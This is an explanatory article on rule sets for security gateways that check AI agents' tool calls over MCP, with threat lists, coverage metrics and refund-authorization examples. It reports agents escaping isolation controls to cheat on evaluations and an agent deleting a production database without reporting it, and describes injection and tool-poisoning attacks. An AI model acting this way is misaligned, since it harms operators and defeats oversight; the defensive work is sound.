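# Security rule sets for tool-using AI agents: what they must cover and how to test them

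## How a gateway checks an agent's tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. A tool is a function that another program runs, such as querying a database, sending an email or executing a shell command. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a structured request, called a tool call, that contains the tool's name and arguments. Other software then executes the request. A security gateway sits between the agent and its tools, checks each call, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The gateway decides using a rule set, which consists of patterns, schemas, lists and permissions.

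The best-known threat to tool-using agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the model will read it (a web page, an email, a comment in a file) so that the model treats it as an instruction. But a tool call can also do harm without any text from an attacker, so this section begins with the call itself and the route it takes.

### The route of a call

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find customers with invoices more than 60 days overdue and email the list to Dana in finance. The company has connected the agent to an invoice database and an email service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets servers offer tools to agents. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI services.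 In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

MCP splits the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that the employee types into; it exchanges text with the model and keeps the conversation. It runs a separate client for each server connection. The servers offer the tools, and each may be a local process or a remote service, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026).

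Before the model can use any tools, the client sends each server a `tools/list` request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the server replies with each tool's name, an explanation of what the tool does, and an input schema that declares its arguments. Together these make up the tool description, which the host gives to the model along with the employee's request. In the example, the model finds a tool named `find_invoices` and writes a call to it with the arguments `{"min_days_overdue": 60}`. The client sends this call to the server in a `tools/call` message, and the server runs the query and returns the rows. The model reads the rows and then writes a call to `send_email` with Dana's address and the list as arguments. The loop continues until the model answers without calling a tool.

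A gateway can be a separate process between the client and the server. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* describes an open-source example from the security company Tuskira. The agent registers the gateway as its MCP server and sends a key and a profile name with every request. The gateway checks the key, then checks whether the profile covers the tool. If the profile doesn't cover it, the gateway returns an error to the agent, adds a log entry and sends nothing to the server. Otherwise, the gateway takes the real credential from an encrypted store and attaches it to the outgoing request, so the agent never holds the password or token.

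Other gateways run inside the host. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime (the program that runs the agent's loop) with a built-in permission check, and *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a plug-in for agents that run on the OpenClaw software. MCP keeps the full conversation in the host, so a separate gateway receives `send_email` and its arguments but not the employee's request, unless the host forwards it. A gateway inside the host can read both the call and the request. It can also cover functions that don't go through MCP, such as the host's own shell and file access.

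### Where a gateway can act

A gateway can first check tools when a server lists them, because it receives the descriptions before the model does. It can remove tools the agent doesn't need, or compare a description with a previously approved copy. Descriptions may also include annotations, which are optional fields about how a tool behaves. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A rule that admits any tool labelled harmless by its own server therefore depends on that server labelling its tools accurately.

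Trimming the list of tools a model sees doesn't enforce permissions, because the model can still write a call to a hidden tool, for instance if injected text supplied its name. Tuskira's gateway catches such calls by checking permission again when the model makes them. Jin and colleagues likewise separate registration, which makes a tool visible to the model, from authorization, which lets a particular call run.

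A gateway has the most information to check when an agent sends a tool call, because it receives the tool name, every argument and the sender's credentials before the tool runs. Li uses this point to reject certain control characters in shell commands, check file paths and refuse connections to private network addresses. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages sent over HTTP also carry the tool name in a header, and the MCP release post recommends that gateways use it to authorize calls without parsing the body. This method is fast but rather coarse, as the specification's example tool, `execute_sql`, shows. The tool takes a region and a query, and its server marks the region for copying into a header but leaves the query in the body. A gateway that reads only headers would have the tool name and the region, but could not distinguish a query that reads one row from a query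 that deletes a table.

When a result returns, the gateway can strip secrets from it or look for injected instructions before the model reads it. PRISM first scores the returned text with quick pattern matching and sends only suspicious text to a separate scanner, which may consult a second language model. If the scanner fails, PRISM adds a limited amount to the session's risk score but does not block. These checks protect later calls, but they cannot undo what the completed call did, such as deleting a table or sending an email.

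A gateway inside the host can also act when an agent hands a task to another agent. PRISM refuses to start a new agent once the session's risk score is high enough, while Agentao records which agent started which and puts the new agent's tool calls through the same permission check as its parent's. A gateway that runs as a separate process can detect the handover only if it is made through a tool call. Deciding how much of the parent's authority the new agent should have is harder, and grants across agents must specify it.

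### What never reaches the gateway

A gateway checks messages, but it does not control what the server's code does after it forwards a call to `find_invoices`. That code could run the query, copy the rows to another machine over its own connection, and still return an ordinary result. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their runtime cannot guarantee that an outside service behaves correctly after the runtime has authorized the request.

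Local servers make this worse because they usually run with the user's own rights, so an attacker who controls one can read the user's files without a tool call. Approval at installation doesn't help for long either. According to the NSA paper, an approved server can often gain new capabilities or data access without fresh approval, so a service that was benign when reviewed "could later access sensitive resources on demand".

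Direct network access is the other large gap. An agent with a shell tool can start a program that opens its own network connections, and the gateway checks only the command that started it. Li states that PRISM is neither a complete operating-system sandbox nor a general outbound firewall. To close this gap, an operator needs both or something like them. Keeping credentials in the gateway helps a little, because an agent that reaches an outside service by another route won't have a token. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that enforcement has to extend beyond the gateway to the places where code executes and where data leaves.

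### Kinds of rule

Text patterns match known warning signs in a string, such as a phrase that tells a model to disregard its instructions or a command that deletes files. The same text can be written in many ways, so PRISM converts variant characters to a standard form, removes invisible ones and undoes some encoding before matching.

A schema check tests whether a call's arguments have the declared fields, types, ranges and permitted values. If the schema declares `min_days_overdue` as an integer, the check rejects the word "all". For `send_email`, it will probably accept any string formatted as an email address, regardless of who owns the mailbox. How much the check catches depends on how strict the schema is. For a tool that takes no arguments, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends a schema that accepts only an empty object, but it also permits one that accepts an object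 with any fields.

An allowlist permits only the tools it lists, while a denylist permits every tool except those it lists. If a server adds a new tool, a gateway using an allowlist will block it, but one using a denylist will let it run.

A grant is a recorded permission for a named caller to perform a named operation on a named resource, for example "the invoice agent may read the invoice table". It is only as reliable as the gateway's identification of the caller. Help Net Security warns that in Tuskira's product, a caller whose key has no profile attached can choose its own profile, so anyone who steals such a key can choose the profile with the most permissions. Binding each key to one profile prevents this.

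Some rules take earlier calls into account. An email to an outside address may be unremarkable by itself but alarming just after the agent has read the whole customer table. PRISM keeps a risk score for each session that expires over time. As the score rises, PRISM adds a warning to the model's prompt, then blocks high-risk tools, then stops new agents from starting. Such rules require a way to group related calls, and MCP no longer provides one. Its July 2026 version removed sessions, so each request is now independent. A server that needs to keep state across calls returns an identifier, which the model passes back in later calls. A gateway outside the host has to link calls some other way, perhaps by the caller's key.

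### Allow, block or hold

However many rules a gateway has, each call ends in one of three decisions. It runs, it does not run, or it waits for a person. Jin and colleagues set out the order in which Agentao gets there, and the order does a good deal of the work:

1. The runtime blocks anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions.
2. In read-only mode it blocks any tool that lacks a read-only mark.
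3. It blocks whatever the restrictions for this particular run forbid.
4. It goes through the host's rules, then the rules of the chosen permission mode, and the first rule that matches decides.
5. If no rule matches, it holds the call when the tool's entry requires confirmation, and otherwise allows it.

A broad host rule that permits all file edits cannot override a restriction on the current run, because the runtime checks the restriction first. The procedure is conservative, as Jin and colleagues describe it, for malformed calls and unknown tools. But its last step allows a registered tool to run if no rule mentions it and nobody marked it for confirmation, so for these tools the rule set works as a denylist.

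After a gateway blocks a call, the model can usually try again. Agentao returns the refusal to the model and continues the loop, and MCP recommends that clients pass error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This helps when the model got a date format wrong, but it also means that a rule has to handle a series of attempts, each influenced by the last refusal.

Holding a call for approval works only if the person can judge it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that clients show the arguments before sending them. Someone asked to approve "send_email" can't judge the call from the tool's name alone, but may well notice a problem if they also see the recipient and the attached list.

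### The cause of a call and its effect

Suppose the agent calls `send_email` with the list of overdue customers and an address outside the company. This call could have several causes. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in the comment field of an invoice, or the model may have picked the wrong Dana from the address book. A malicious tool provider may have written a tool description with an instruction to copy all mail to an outside address. Or the permissions may have been too broad from the start, as in the NSA paper's example of a GitHub server to which users grant blanket access, so that its tools can read private code repositories and write to public ones.

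An agent may also pursue its task by unauthorized means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations circumvented the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A primary driver was the agents' attempt to cheat on their tasks by looking up solutions. OpenAI counts their behavior among "dangerous actions that no human directed".

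This last cause does not entirely fit the usual assumptions. Jin and colleagues assume that the language model is unreliable but not malicious. Attackers may manipulate it, and it may misunderstand a policy or choose an unsafe action. A rule set based on this assumption is designed for occasional violations. It may work less well against an agent that keeps looking for a way around the rules because the task seems to require one.

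For the outside email, the gateway may receive the same message in every case, with the same tool, address and list, and the same data leaves the company. A detector of injected text checks whether something the model read resembles an attacker's instruction, so it has nothing to flag when the model picks the wrong Dana. It can also flag a harmless call, such as when an employee asks the agent to file a security bulletin that quotes an injection attempt and the agent files it correctly. Detectors are still worth having because suspicious text is a fair reason to tighten the rules for the rest of a session, which is how PRISM uses it. But the decision to allow the email should come from a rule about email that considers the sender, the recipient and the contents.

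### Measured coverage and false positives

Testers measure how well a rule set makes these decisions by running test calls whose correct outcome they know. Measured coverage, also called recall, is the share of test attacks in a class that the rules stop. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate test calls that the rules stop.

For example, an invoice agent might have rules that allow mail only to the company's own domain, limit each read to 500 rows and forbid deletion. A tester sends ten calls through the gateway and treats the attacks as a single class for simplicity.

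| Call | Type | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices more than 60 days overdue | Legitimate | Allow |
| Read one customer's contact details | Legitimate | Allow |
| Read this month's unpaid invoices | Legitimate | Allow |
| Mail the overdue list to Dana | Legitimate | Allow |
| Mail a summary to Dana's manager | Legitimate | Allow |
| Mail a reminder to a customer | Legitimate | Block |
| Mail the customer list to an outside address | Attack | Block |
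| Read the entire customer table | Attack | Block |
| Delete invoice records | Attack | Block |
| Mail the customer list to a colleague with no right to it | Attack | Allow |

The rules stop three attacks out of four, so measured coverage is 75 percent. They also stop one legitimate call out of six, a false-positive rate of about 17 percent. Both figures are needed to judge the rules, since a gateway that blocks every call has 100 percent coverage but also a 100 percent false-positive rate.

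Changing one rule affects both coverage and the false-positive rate. If the operator removes the limit on mail domains, the customer gets the reminder and the false-positive rate falls to zero, but the customer list also goes out and coverage drops to 50 percent. If the operator instead holds all mail for a person to review, and the tester counts held calls as stopped, coverage rises to 100 percent and the false-positive rate to 50 percent, because three of the six legitimate calls are emails. Counting held calls as stopped is debatable, because the reviewer will presumably release Dana's list within a minute or two and might also release the one to the unauthorized colleague. A tester therefore has to report held calls separately or explain how they count toward the score.

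## Listing the attacks a gateway must address

In the ten test calls for the invoice agent, all the attacks are in one class. A real rule set has to handle many classes, and any count of those it covers depends on a list someone drew up beforehand. If the list omits a class, nobody writes a rule or a test for it, and the coverage figure does not drop.

Several organizations publish lists of attacks on agents. These lists are useful for finding omissions but are a poor starting point, because they describe agents in general without covering which tools a particular agent has or what damage it could do with them.

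### Starting from the deployment

Suppose the company from the invoice example builds a larger agent. The agent has a database tool for reading and updating invoices and customer records, and a shell for running report scripts. It also uses two MCP servers run by outside companies, a ticket tracker and a web search service. It delegates drafting letters for overdue accounts to a helper agent.

The list begins with an inventory. For each tool, the company writes down the worst thing the tool could do, which may be far from its purpose. The shell is there to run report scripts, but it can start any program that its user account may start. A web search sends its query to an outside company, so it can reveal a customer's name and debt. The inventory also covers the data (invoices, customer records and the credentials on the machine) and the callers (the finance staff, a nightly job and the helper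 agent). The callers shouldn't all have the same rights.

Next, the company lists the possible harms. It might name five: customer data leaves the company, someone alters or deletes records, an unwanted program runs on a company machine, an employee reads data they have no right to, or the agent runs up a large bill. The company then identifies the tools that could cause each harm. Customer data could leave in a ticket, in a search query, or over a connection that a shell command opens. These routes need separate rows because each needs a different rule.

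The list mostly doesn't need separate rows for different causes, because an attacker or a mistake can produce the same harmful call. In a talk hosted by the Open Source Security Foundation and summarized by OpenSSF (2026), Angela McNeal of Thread AI described how an agent processing a single claim might pull the records of an entire family plan to be thorough, with no attacker involved. A list organized by harm includes this case, which a list organized by attacker would probably miss.

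*Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), similarly covers deployment patterns before threats. It separates threats specific to MCP from those it calls "MCP contextualized", presumably older threats that take a new form in MCP. The distinction is useful because a company may already have controls for unsafe database queries but is unlikely to have any for a tool description that misleads a model.

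### Four public lists

Two of the lists come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that publishes free security guidance. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which had more than 100 contributors, in December 2025. It lists only ten risks, so each is broad. A gateway that runs as a separate process can observe each risk only to the extent that it appears in the messages the gateway receives.

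| Entry | Risk | What the gateway can observe |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Injected text in tool results, and the calls that follow |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The calls, though each may comply with policy |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The key or token that comes with each call |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Tool descriptions and changes to them, but not server code |
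| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The command, but not what the program then does |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Writes to memory, if memory is a tool |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Messages between agents, if they travel as tool calls |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | Repeated or unusually frequent calls |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | The call awaiting approval, but not what the agent told the person |
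| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent's calls, but not its aims |

Some of these entries name a cause and others an effect, so one incident can belong to several. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites an incident at the coding platform Replit as an example of a rogue agent. According to *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), the agent invented a maintenance task, ran a command that deleted the production database, and did not report the deletion. A gateway would have received a deletion command like any other, so a list for a gateway should put the incident under destructive database calls, whatever the agent's motive.

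Sotiropoulos also gives an example of tool misuse that is hard for a gateway to catch. A crafted request leads an agent to treat valid records as old ones and delete them. The agent then sends a summary and the affected data out through a permitted email or webhook tool. The gateway can observe every call in that chain, but no call breaks a rule.

OWASP's other list, the MCP Top 10, is still in beta. It also lists risks, numbered MCP01 to MCP10, but only those that arise in MCP deployments. A gateway can check for command injection (MCP05) in a call's arguments. It can't observe "shadow" servers (MCP09), because staff set them up without approval and connect to them directly. Lack of audit and telemetry (MCP08) isn't an attack, but a gateway can largely fix it by logging calls.

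Some entries are broader than their names suggest. "Tool poisoning" usually means hiding instructions to the model in a tool description, but OWASP defines MCP03 to include compromised tool outputs. MCP03 therefore overlaps with prompt injection through context (MCP06), and a rule that checks only descriptions covers only part of this category.

SAFE-MCP is much finer-grained, with more than 80 attack techniques. It is modeled on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods that attackers use against ordinary computer systems. Each technique has an identifier, which according to OpenSSF lets a security team check whether its design addresses a specific, known attack. For example, SAFE-T1201 is the rug pull, in which a server changes a tool after someone has approved it. A gateway can observe this if the change appears in the tool description. It is less likely to observe an attacker poisoning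 a vector store (a database that an agent searches by similarity of meaning), because the attacker may be able to write to the store without going through the agent.

*MCP-38* falls between these in level of detail. To compile it, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) worked through the MCP specification and asked what an attacker could "control, inject, forge, or exhaust" at each layer. They compared the candidates with existing lists and discarded any for which they found no documented attack, in a laboratory or in real use, which left 38 threats. Requiring evidence excludes speculation, but also attacks that nobody has carried out yet. They grouped the threats by the kind of remedy each needs, which helps rule writers because threats with the same remedy may well share a rule.

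Many of the 38 attacks produce messages that a gateway can check, such as a request for a file outside the permitted folder. Others occur on the machine where a program escapes its sandbox, in the network through DNS rebinding (redirecting a trusted web address to an attacker's machine), or in the user, who may approve requests without reading them after seeing too many (approval fatigue).

For a few entries, a gateway can see only some of the attacks covered. Shen and colleagues describe command injection (MCP-07) as unchecked model output reaching a tool that runs shell commands, but the evidence they cite includes a flaw in mcp-remote, a client package. A malicious server could exploit this flaw to run commands on a user's machine by supplying a crafted address during sign-in. The agent hasn't made a tool call at that point, so a rule that checks shell arguments wouldn't catch the attack.

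Neither this list nor the still longer SAFE-MCP covers everything in the other. MCP-38 has an entry for reconnaissance, in which an attacker reads tool descriptions to learn what an agent can do. SourcePulse's *safe-mcp*, a summary of SAFE-MCP, notes that SAFE-MCP's reconnaissance category has no techniques specific to MCP. The identifiers are also easy to confuse, because OWASP's MCP05 is command injection but MCP-05 in Shen and colleagues' list is excessive permissions.

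### A coverage table for the example

The company goes through the public lists entry by entry and finds several attacks it had missed. One of the two outside servers could give its tool the same name as the other's, so the model's call might go to the wrong company. A server might change a tool after approval. Individually harmless results could add up to a sensitive profile of a customer.

Memory poisoning doesn't apply, because this agent keeps no memory between tasks. The company should write that reason down, as it will stop being true when someone adds a memory tool.

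| Attack class | Harmful effect | Where the gateway can intercept it | Responsible rule | What others must handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive or overbroad database query | Lost or altered invoices; bulk reading of customer data | At the call | Grants by table and operation; row limit | The database account's own permissions; backups |
| Harmful shell command | Unwanted program runs on a company machine | At the call | Allowlist of programs and arguments | Sandbox; outbound firewall |
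| Poisoned tool description | The model misuses this or another tool | When the server lists its tools | Text patterns; review before first use | Vetting of the server's operator |
| Tool changed after approval | A trusted tool acquires a harmful purpose | When the server lists its tools | Comparison with the approved copy | Changes in server code that leave the description alone |
| Name collision between the two servers | Company data goes to the wrong server | When the servers list their tools | Unique names, each tied to one server | Identity checks on the servers |
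| Injected instructions in a tool result | Any other effect in this table | When the result returns | Text patterns; stricter rules for later calls | Text that reaches the model by other routes |
| Data sent out in a permitted call | Customer data ends up in a ticket or search query | At the call | Limits on contents for each destination | What the outside company does with the data |
| Helper agent with too much authority | The helper reads or changes data that its task doesn't need | At the handover, if it is a tool call, and at each of the helper's calls | Separate, narrower grant for the helper | A distinct identity for the helper |
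| Runaway calls | Large bill; slow database | At the call | Limits on rate and cost | Spending cap at the model provider |
| Harmless results that together reveal a secret | A caller obtains a profile they may not have | No single call reveals it | None | Separation of the data before the agent can read it |
| Misleading request for approval | A person approves a harmful call | While the gateway holds the call | None; the gateway can only show the arguments | Training; fewer requests |
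| Unapproved server | Calls run without any check | Nowhere | None | Inventory of servers; network controls |

Injected instructions are the only cause with its own row, because a gateway can check for them in the text that tools return. If that check misses an instruction to delete invoices, the permissions on the invoice table should still block the deletion.

Every row has an entry in the last column, even where the rule is strong. For example, a grant can block a deletion made through the database tool, but a script in the shell might connect to the same database with a password found on the machine, so the database account needs its own restrictions.

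### Mapped coverage and how it misleads

Mapped coverage is the share of listed attack classes for which the rule set has at least one rule. In the table, nine of the twelve classes have a rule, so mapped coverage is 75 percent. This figure involves no testing, so it would be the same even if the text patterns missed every poisoned description.

The figure also depends on how finely the list divides attacks. If the company merged the rows for poisoned descriptions, changed tools and name collisions, the same rules would cover seven of ten classes, or 70 percent. If it excluded the three classes that have no rule as out of scope, the figure would rise to 100 percent. Against OWASP's agentic list, the nine rules fall under six of the ten entries (ASI01 to ASI05 and ASI08), or 60 percent.

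Shen and colleagues' comparison of five real security products against their 38 categories has the same problem. They credited Enkrypt AI's scanner, MCP-Scan and Akto's proxy with four categories each, Promptfoo's proxy with three and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard with two. Each product leaves 34 to 36 categories uncovered.

Shen and colleagues based these figures on their own reading of what the tools do. They report no attacks run against the tools and no detection rates, and some of their readings are open to dispute. For instance, they say Enkrypt AI's scanner can identify data exfiltration, but they don't credit it with covering their category for data exfiltration through tool output. They also say the five tools together cover "at most 18" categories, but their table contains only ten different ones.

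The five tools cover ten of the 38 categories between them, or 26 percent. But Shen and colleagues also map their categories to OWASP's agentic list, where the same ten categories fall under six of the list's ten entries. A vendor selling all five tools together could therefore report either 26 percent or 60 percent coverage for the same product. The lower figure doesn't prove that the tools are weak, because a database rule might stop nearly every attack that matters to a company and still count for only one category in 38.

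Broad entries are also a problem because a single rule may be enough to claim coverage of one. Microsoft's *MCP OWASP Top10 Mapping* rates one of the company's own toolkits against the MCP Top 10 and marks privilege escalation through scope creep (MCP02) as covered, citing a gateway allowlist and a sandbox. OWASP describes this risk as permissions that expand over time, and an allowlist doesn't stop an administrator from gradually adding tools to it. The maker of mcpwall, another tool that checks MCP calls, lists the same entry as out of scope.

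For exposed secrets (MCP01), the two makers reverse their positions. mcpwall's *OWASP MCP Top 10* marks the entry as blocked because a scanner catches credentials in tool-call arguments, while Microsoft claims only partial coverage with a scanner and a component that redacts credentials. Microsoft's more cautious rating is better because OWASP includes long-lived tokens and secrets in model memory or protocol logs, which a scan of arguments doesn't reach. Of the ten entries, mcpwall counts two as blocked, three as partial and five as out of scope, so it covers 20 percent of the list, or 50 percent if partial entries count.

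Sometimes a control has little to do with the attack it is listed against. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists the ability to disable or restrict an agent as a safeguard for ASI07, which it defines as the spoofing, interception or manipulation of messages between agents. Disabling an agent limits the damage once someone notices a forged message, but it doesn't help the receiving agent detect the forgery.

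### Checking the labels

A mapping can also be wrong because someone looked up the wrong number. *MCPSEC*, a set of test attacks for MCP gateways, gives OWASP labels for ten of its twelve attack classes, so readers can compare each label with OWASP's own title.

| Attack class in MCPSEC | Label | OWASP's title for that label | Closer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection evasion | ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Label fits |
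| Tool poisoning and rug pull | ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | ASI04 |
| Parameter constraint bypass | ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | ASI02 |
| Encoded exfiltration | ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | ASI02 |
| Confused deputy | ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | ASI03 |
| Memory poisoning | ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Label fits |
| Tool squatting | ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | ASI04 |
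| Audit tampering | MCP08 | Lack of audit and telemetry | Label fits |
| Request forgery and domain bypass | MCP05 | Command injection and execution | None close |
| Denial of service and resource exhaustion | MCP10 | Context injection and over-sharing | ASI08 |

Only three of the ten labels clearly fit. The label for the confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater authority on the attacker's behalf, is the easiest error to confirm, because Sotiropoulos uses that term in his example for ASI03. Tool squatting (offering a tool under a name that people or models mistake for a trusted one) belongs with the impersonated tools that he places under ASI04. The label for request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, is more debatable, since OWASP's definition of MCP05 mentions API calls.

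The errors don't change mapped coverage, which is 50 percent either way, because the seven labels from the agentic list cover the same five entries (ASI01, ASI02, ASI03, ASI04 and ASI06) before and after correction. But they would mislead a reader looking for tests that deal with stolen authority, who would follow ASI03 to tool poisoning and tool squatting.

More careful mappings have inconsistencies too. Shen and colleagues say that three of their threats, including the rug pull, have no OWASP counterpart, but their table assigns all three to OWASP entries. They also put poisoned tool descriptions under ASI04 and poisoned text in the nested descriptions of a tool's arguments under ASI06, so moving the same hidden instruction down one level changes its category. Some of these inconsistencies are unavoidable because OWASP's entries are broad.

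Each entry in a coverage table should give the version of the public list, the exact rule and one attack the rule is meant to stop, rather than just a tick. A reader can then check the label against its definition, and a tester can run the attack.

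## Schema checks and authorization rules

An online shop gives its customer-service agent a tool named `issue_refund`. The agent needs this tool, so the gateway can't block it entirely, and the rules have to separate refunds the shop wants to pay from those it doesn't. The easiest place to start is the tool's input schema, since an MCP server has to supply one anyway.

### A schema for the refund tool

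MCP servers write input schemas in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing which data a program will accept. A strict schema for the refund tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^ORD-[0-9]{6}$" },
    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20000 },
    "reason": { "type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "wrong_item"] }
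  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The order number must be "ORD-" followed by six digits, the amount must be a whole number of cents up to $200, and the reason must be one of three options. The last two settings are easy to leave out because JSON Schema is lenient by default. A field is optional unless `required` lists it, and a call can include extra fields unless `additionalProperties` is false. Extra fields are a risk if the program behind the tool reads them. For instance, the shop's refund software might still accept an old field named `pay_to`, not mentioned in the tool description, that sends the money to a different account.

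Now take a customer, Ana, who paid $35 for order ORD-104233. The agent makes four calls.

| Call | Order | Amount in cents | Reason | Has Ana identified herself? | Schema check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | ORD-104233 | "all" | Missing | Yes | Reject |
| Out of range | ORD-104233 | 450000 | damaged | Yes | Reject |
| Another customer's order | ORD-104977 | 3500 | damaged | Yes | Accept |
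| Too early | ORD-104233 | 3500 | damaged | No | Accept |

A stricter schema couldn't reject these calls without also rejecting legitimate refunds. The call made too early has exactly the same arguments as the call for the refund Ana may receive a minute later, once the agent has identified her. The call for ORD-104977 is the same one the agent should make if that order's owner asks for a refund.

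JSON Schema compares a call's arguments with fixed limits. It can't look up an order or count earlier calls, so it would also accept a $199 refund on Ana's $35 order, or the same $35 refund five times in a row. It is even less useful for tools that take an SQL query or a shell command as a single string, because almost any text is a valid string.

### Ownership and ordering

To stop the other two calls, the gateway needs rules that use more than the arguments:

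```
issue_refund may run only if
  verify_customer has succeeded in this conversation, and
  the order's customer ID equals the verified customer's ID
```

The ordering rule blocks the refund made too early, and the ownership rule blocks the refund on somebody else's order. A similar rule could cap the refund at what the customer paid minus earlier refunds.

The gateway needs reliable facts to apply these rules. It has to read the order's owner from the shop's database and the verified customer from its own record of the conversation. MCP requests no longer belong to a session, so the gateway must also link the refund to the right verification. If it links calls only by the agent's key, and the agent serves many customers at once, one customer's verification could authorize refunds in another's conversation.

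The model shouldn't supply the customer's ID. If `issue_refund` took the ID as an argument and the gateway compared it with the order's owner, the model could copy the owner's ID from the order record and the check would pass.

A gateway should block a call whenever a value it needs is missing. The ownership rule alone should block the early call, because there is no verified customer to compare with. But if a guest without an account placed the order, both customer IDs are empty, and the check can pass because many programming languages treat two empty values as equal.

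### How much of a policy such rules can enforce

A refund tool is an easy example, and other requirements might be harder to express as rules like these. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, examined how much such rules can cover. It calls them symbolic guardrails, meaning that ordinary program code checks the call, rather than a second language model.

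In a review of 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of tool-using agents, 49 (61 percent) gave the agent no security or safety rules, so it had to rely on common sense. Another 19 (24 percent) stated only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining that word. So 85 percent gave no requirement that anyone could verify. Only seven did, for example by forbidding the agent to cancel a flight that the passenger had already partly flown. The remaining five were unclear.

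When Hong and colleagues tried to reconstruct the unstated rules from the test data, they found contradictions. One benchmark for customer-relations agents expects the agent to refuse a question about whether a sales lead qualifies, but to answer an almost identical question in another task, so no rule could satisfy both.

The paper then takes three benchmarks and classifies each requirement by whether program code could enforce it. MedAgentBench had no security policy, so the paper uses one that language models wrote, partly through an automated hazard analysis.

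| Benchmark | Agent's work | Enforceable requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| Total | | 93 of 126 | 74% |

The total depends heavily on the medical policy. For the two benchmarks that came with their own policies, the share is 86 percent.

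Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95 percent) need only simple checks. About two thirds need API validation, Hong and colleagues' term for checking a call's arguments and the relevant stored data before the tool runs. The ownership rule for refunds is an example. The other simple methods are schema checks, a fixed confirmation prompt and fixed text for certain replies. The remaining five requirements, all medical, need rules about the order of calls or the movement of data.

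A check that is simple to run can still be hard to write if it requires specialist knowledge. Hong and colleagues implemented 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements. Another was already in the benchmark, and the remaining ten needed medical knowledge they didn't have, such as the correct dosage unit for each drug.

The remaining 26 percent of requirements concern tone, invented information, the order of questions in a conversation, or judgment. For instance, τ²-bench forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder substitute that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that, but the tool will stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

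### Violations and completed tasks

In the last part of the study, Hong and colleagues ran the agents with and without the rules. The agents' prompts contained the full policy in both cases, so the runs without rules show how often a model breaks a policy it was given.

| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, without rules | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
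| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, hostile user | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

When the medical agent had only generic web-request tools instead of a separate tool for each operation, the violation rate rose to 39 percent with ordinary users and 78 percent with hostile ones. Single-operation tools evidently prevent some mistakes before any rule applies.

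With the rules enforced, violations fell to zero in every test. The same rules both blocked calls and counted violations, so this result was guaranteed and is not evidence that the rules were correct or complete. The violation rates without enforcement are more informative, though newer models would probably do better, given how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o.

Task completion rose in every comparison, but the gain was statistically significant only on CAR-bench and on MedAgentBench with separate tools. A rule that blocks too much would lower completion. The τ²-bench test had just 50 tasks, so it could detect only a large difference. Hong and colleagues suggest that completion rises because the error message after a blocked call leads the agent to a permitted action, when it would otherwise have finished with a wrong one.

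### Why a fixed domain matters

All of these agents have a fixed domain. An airline agent has a short list of tools, each of which performs a known operation on a known kind of record, so a rule writer can work out what must be true before each tool runs. A general-purpose agent with a shell and a web browser can do almost anything, and the right rule for one task may be wrong for the next. For example, the agent may need to delete a folder when the user asks it to clear old files, but deleting that folder when the user asks for a backup could destroy the files they wanted to keep.

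The benchmark review fits this explanation. Five of the 25 fixed-domain benchmarks have verifiable rules for the whole agent, while none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents do, though one has verifiable rules for individual tasks. This is weak evidence, because most fixed-domain benchmarks also lack such rules, and the fact that nobody wrote them doesn't show that nobody could. Still, the 74 percent comes from three fixed-domain agents, and there is no good reason to expect the same share for a coding assistant.

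### What a rule set stops

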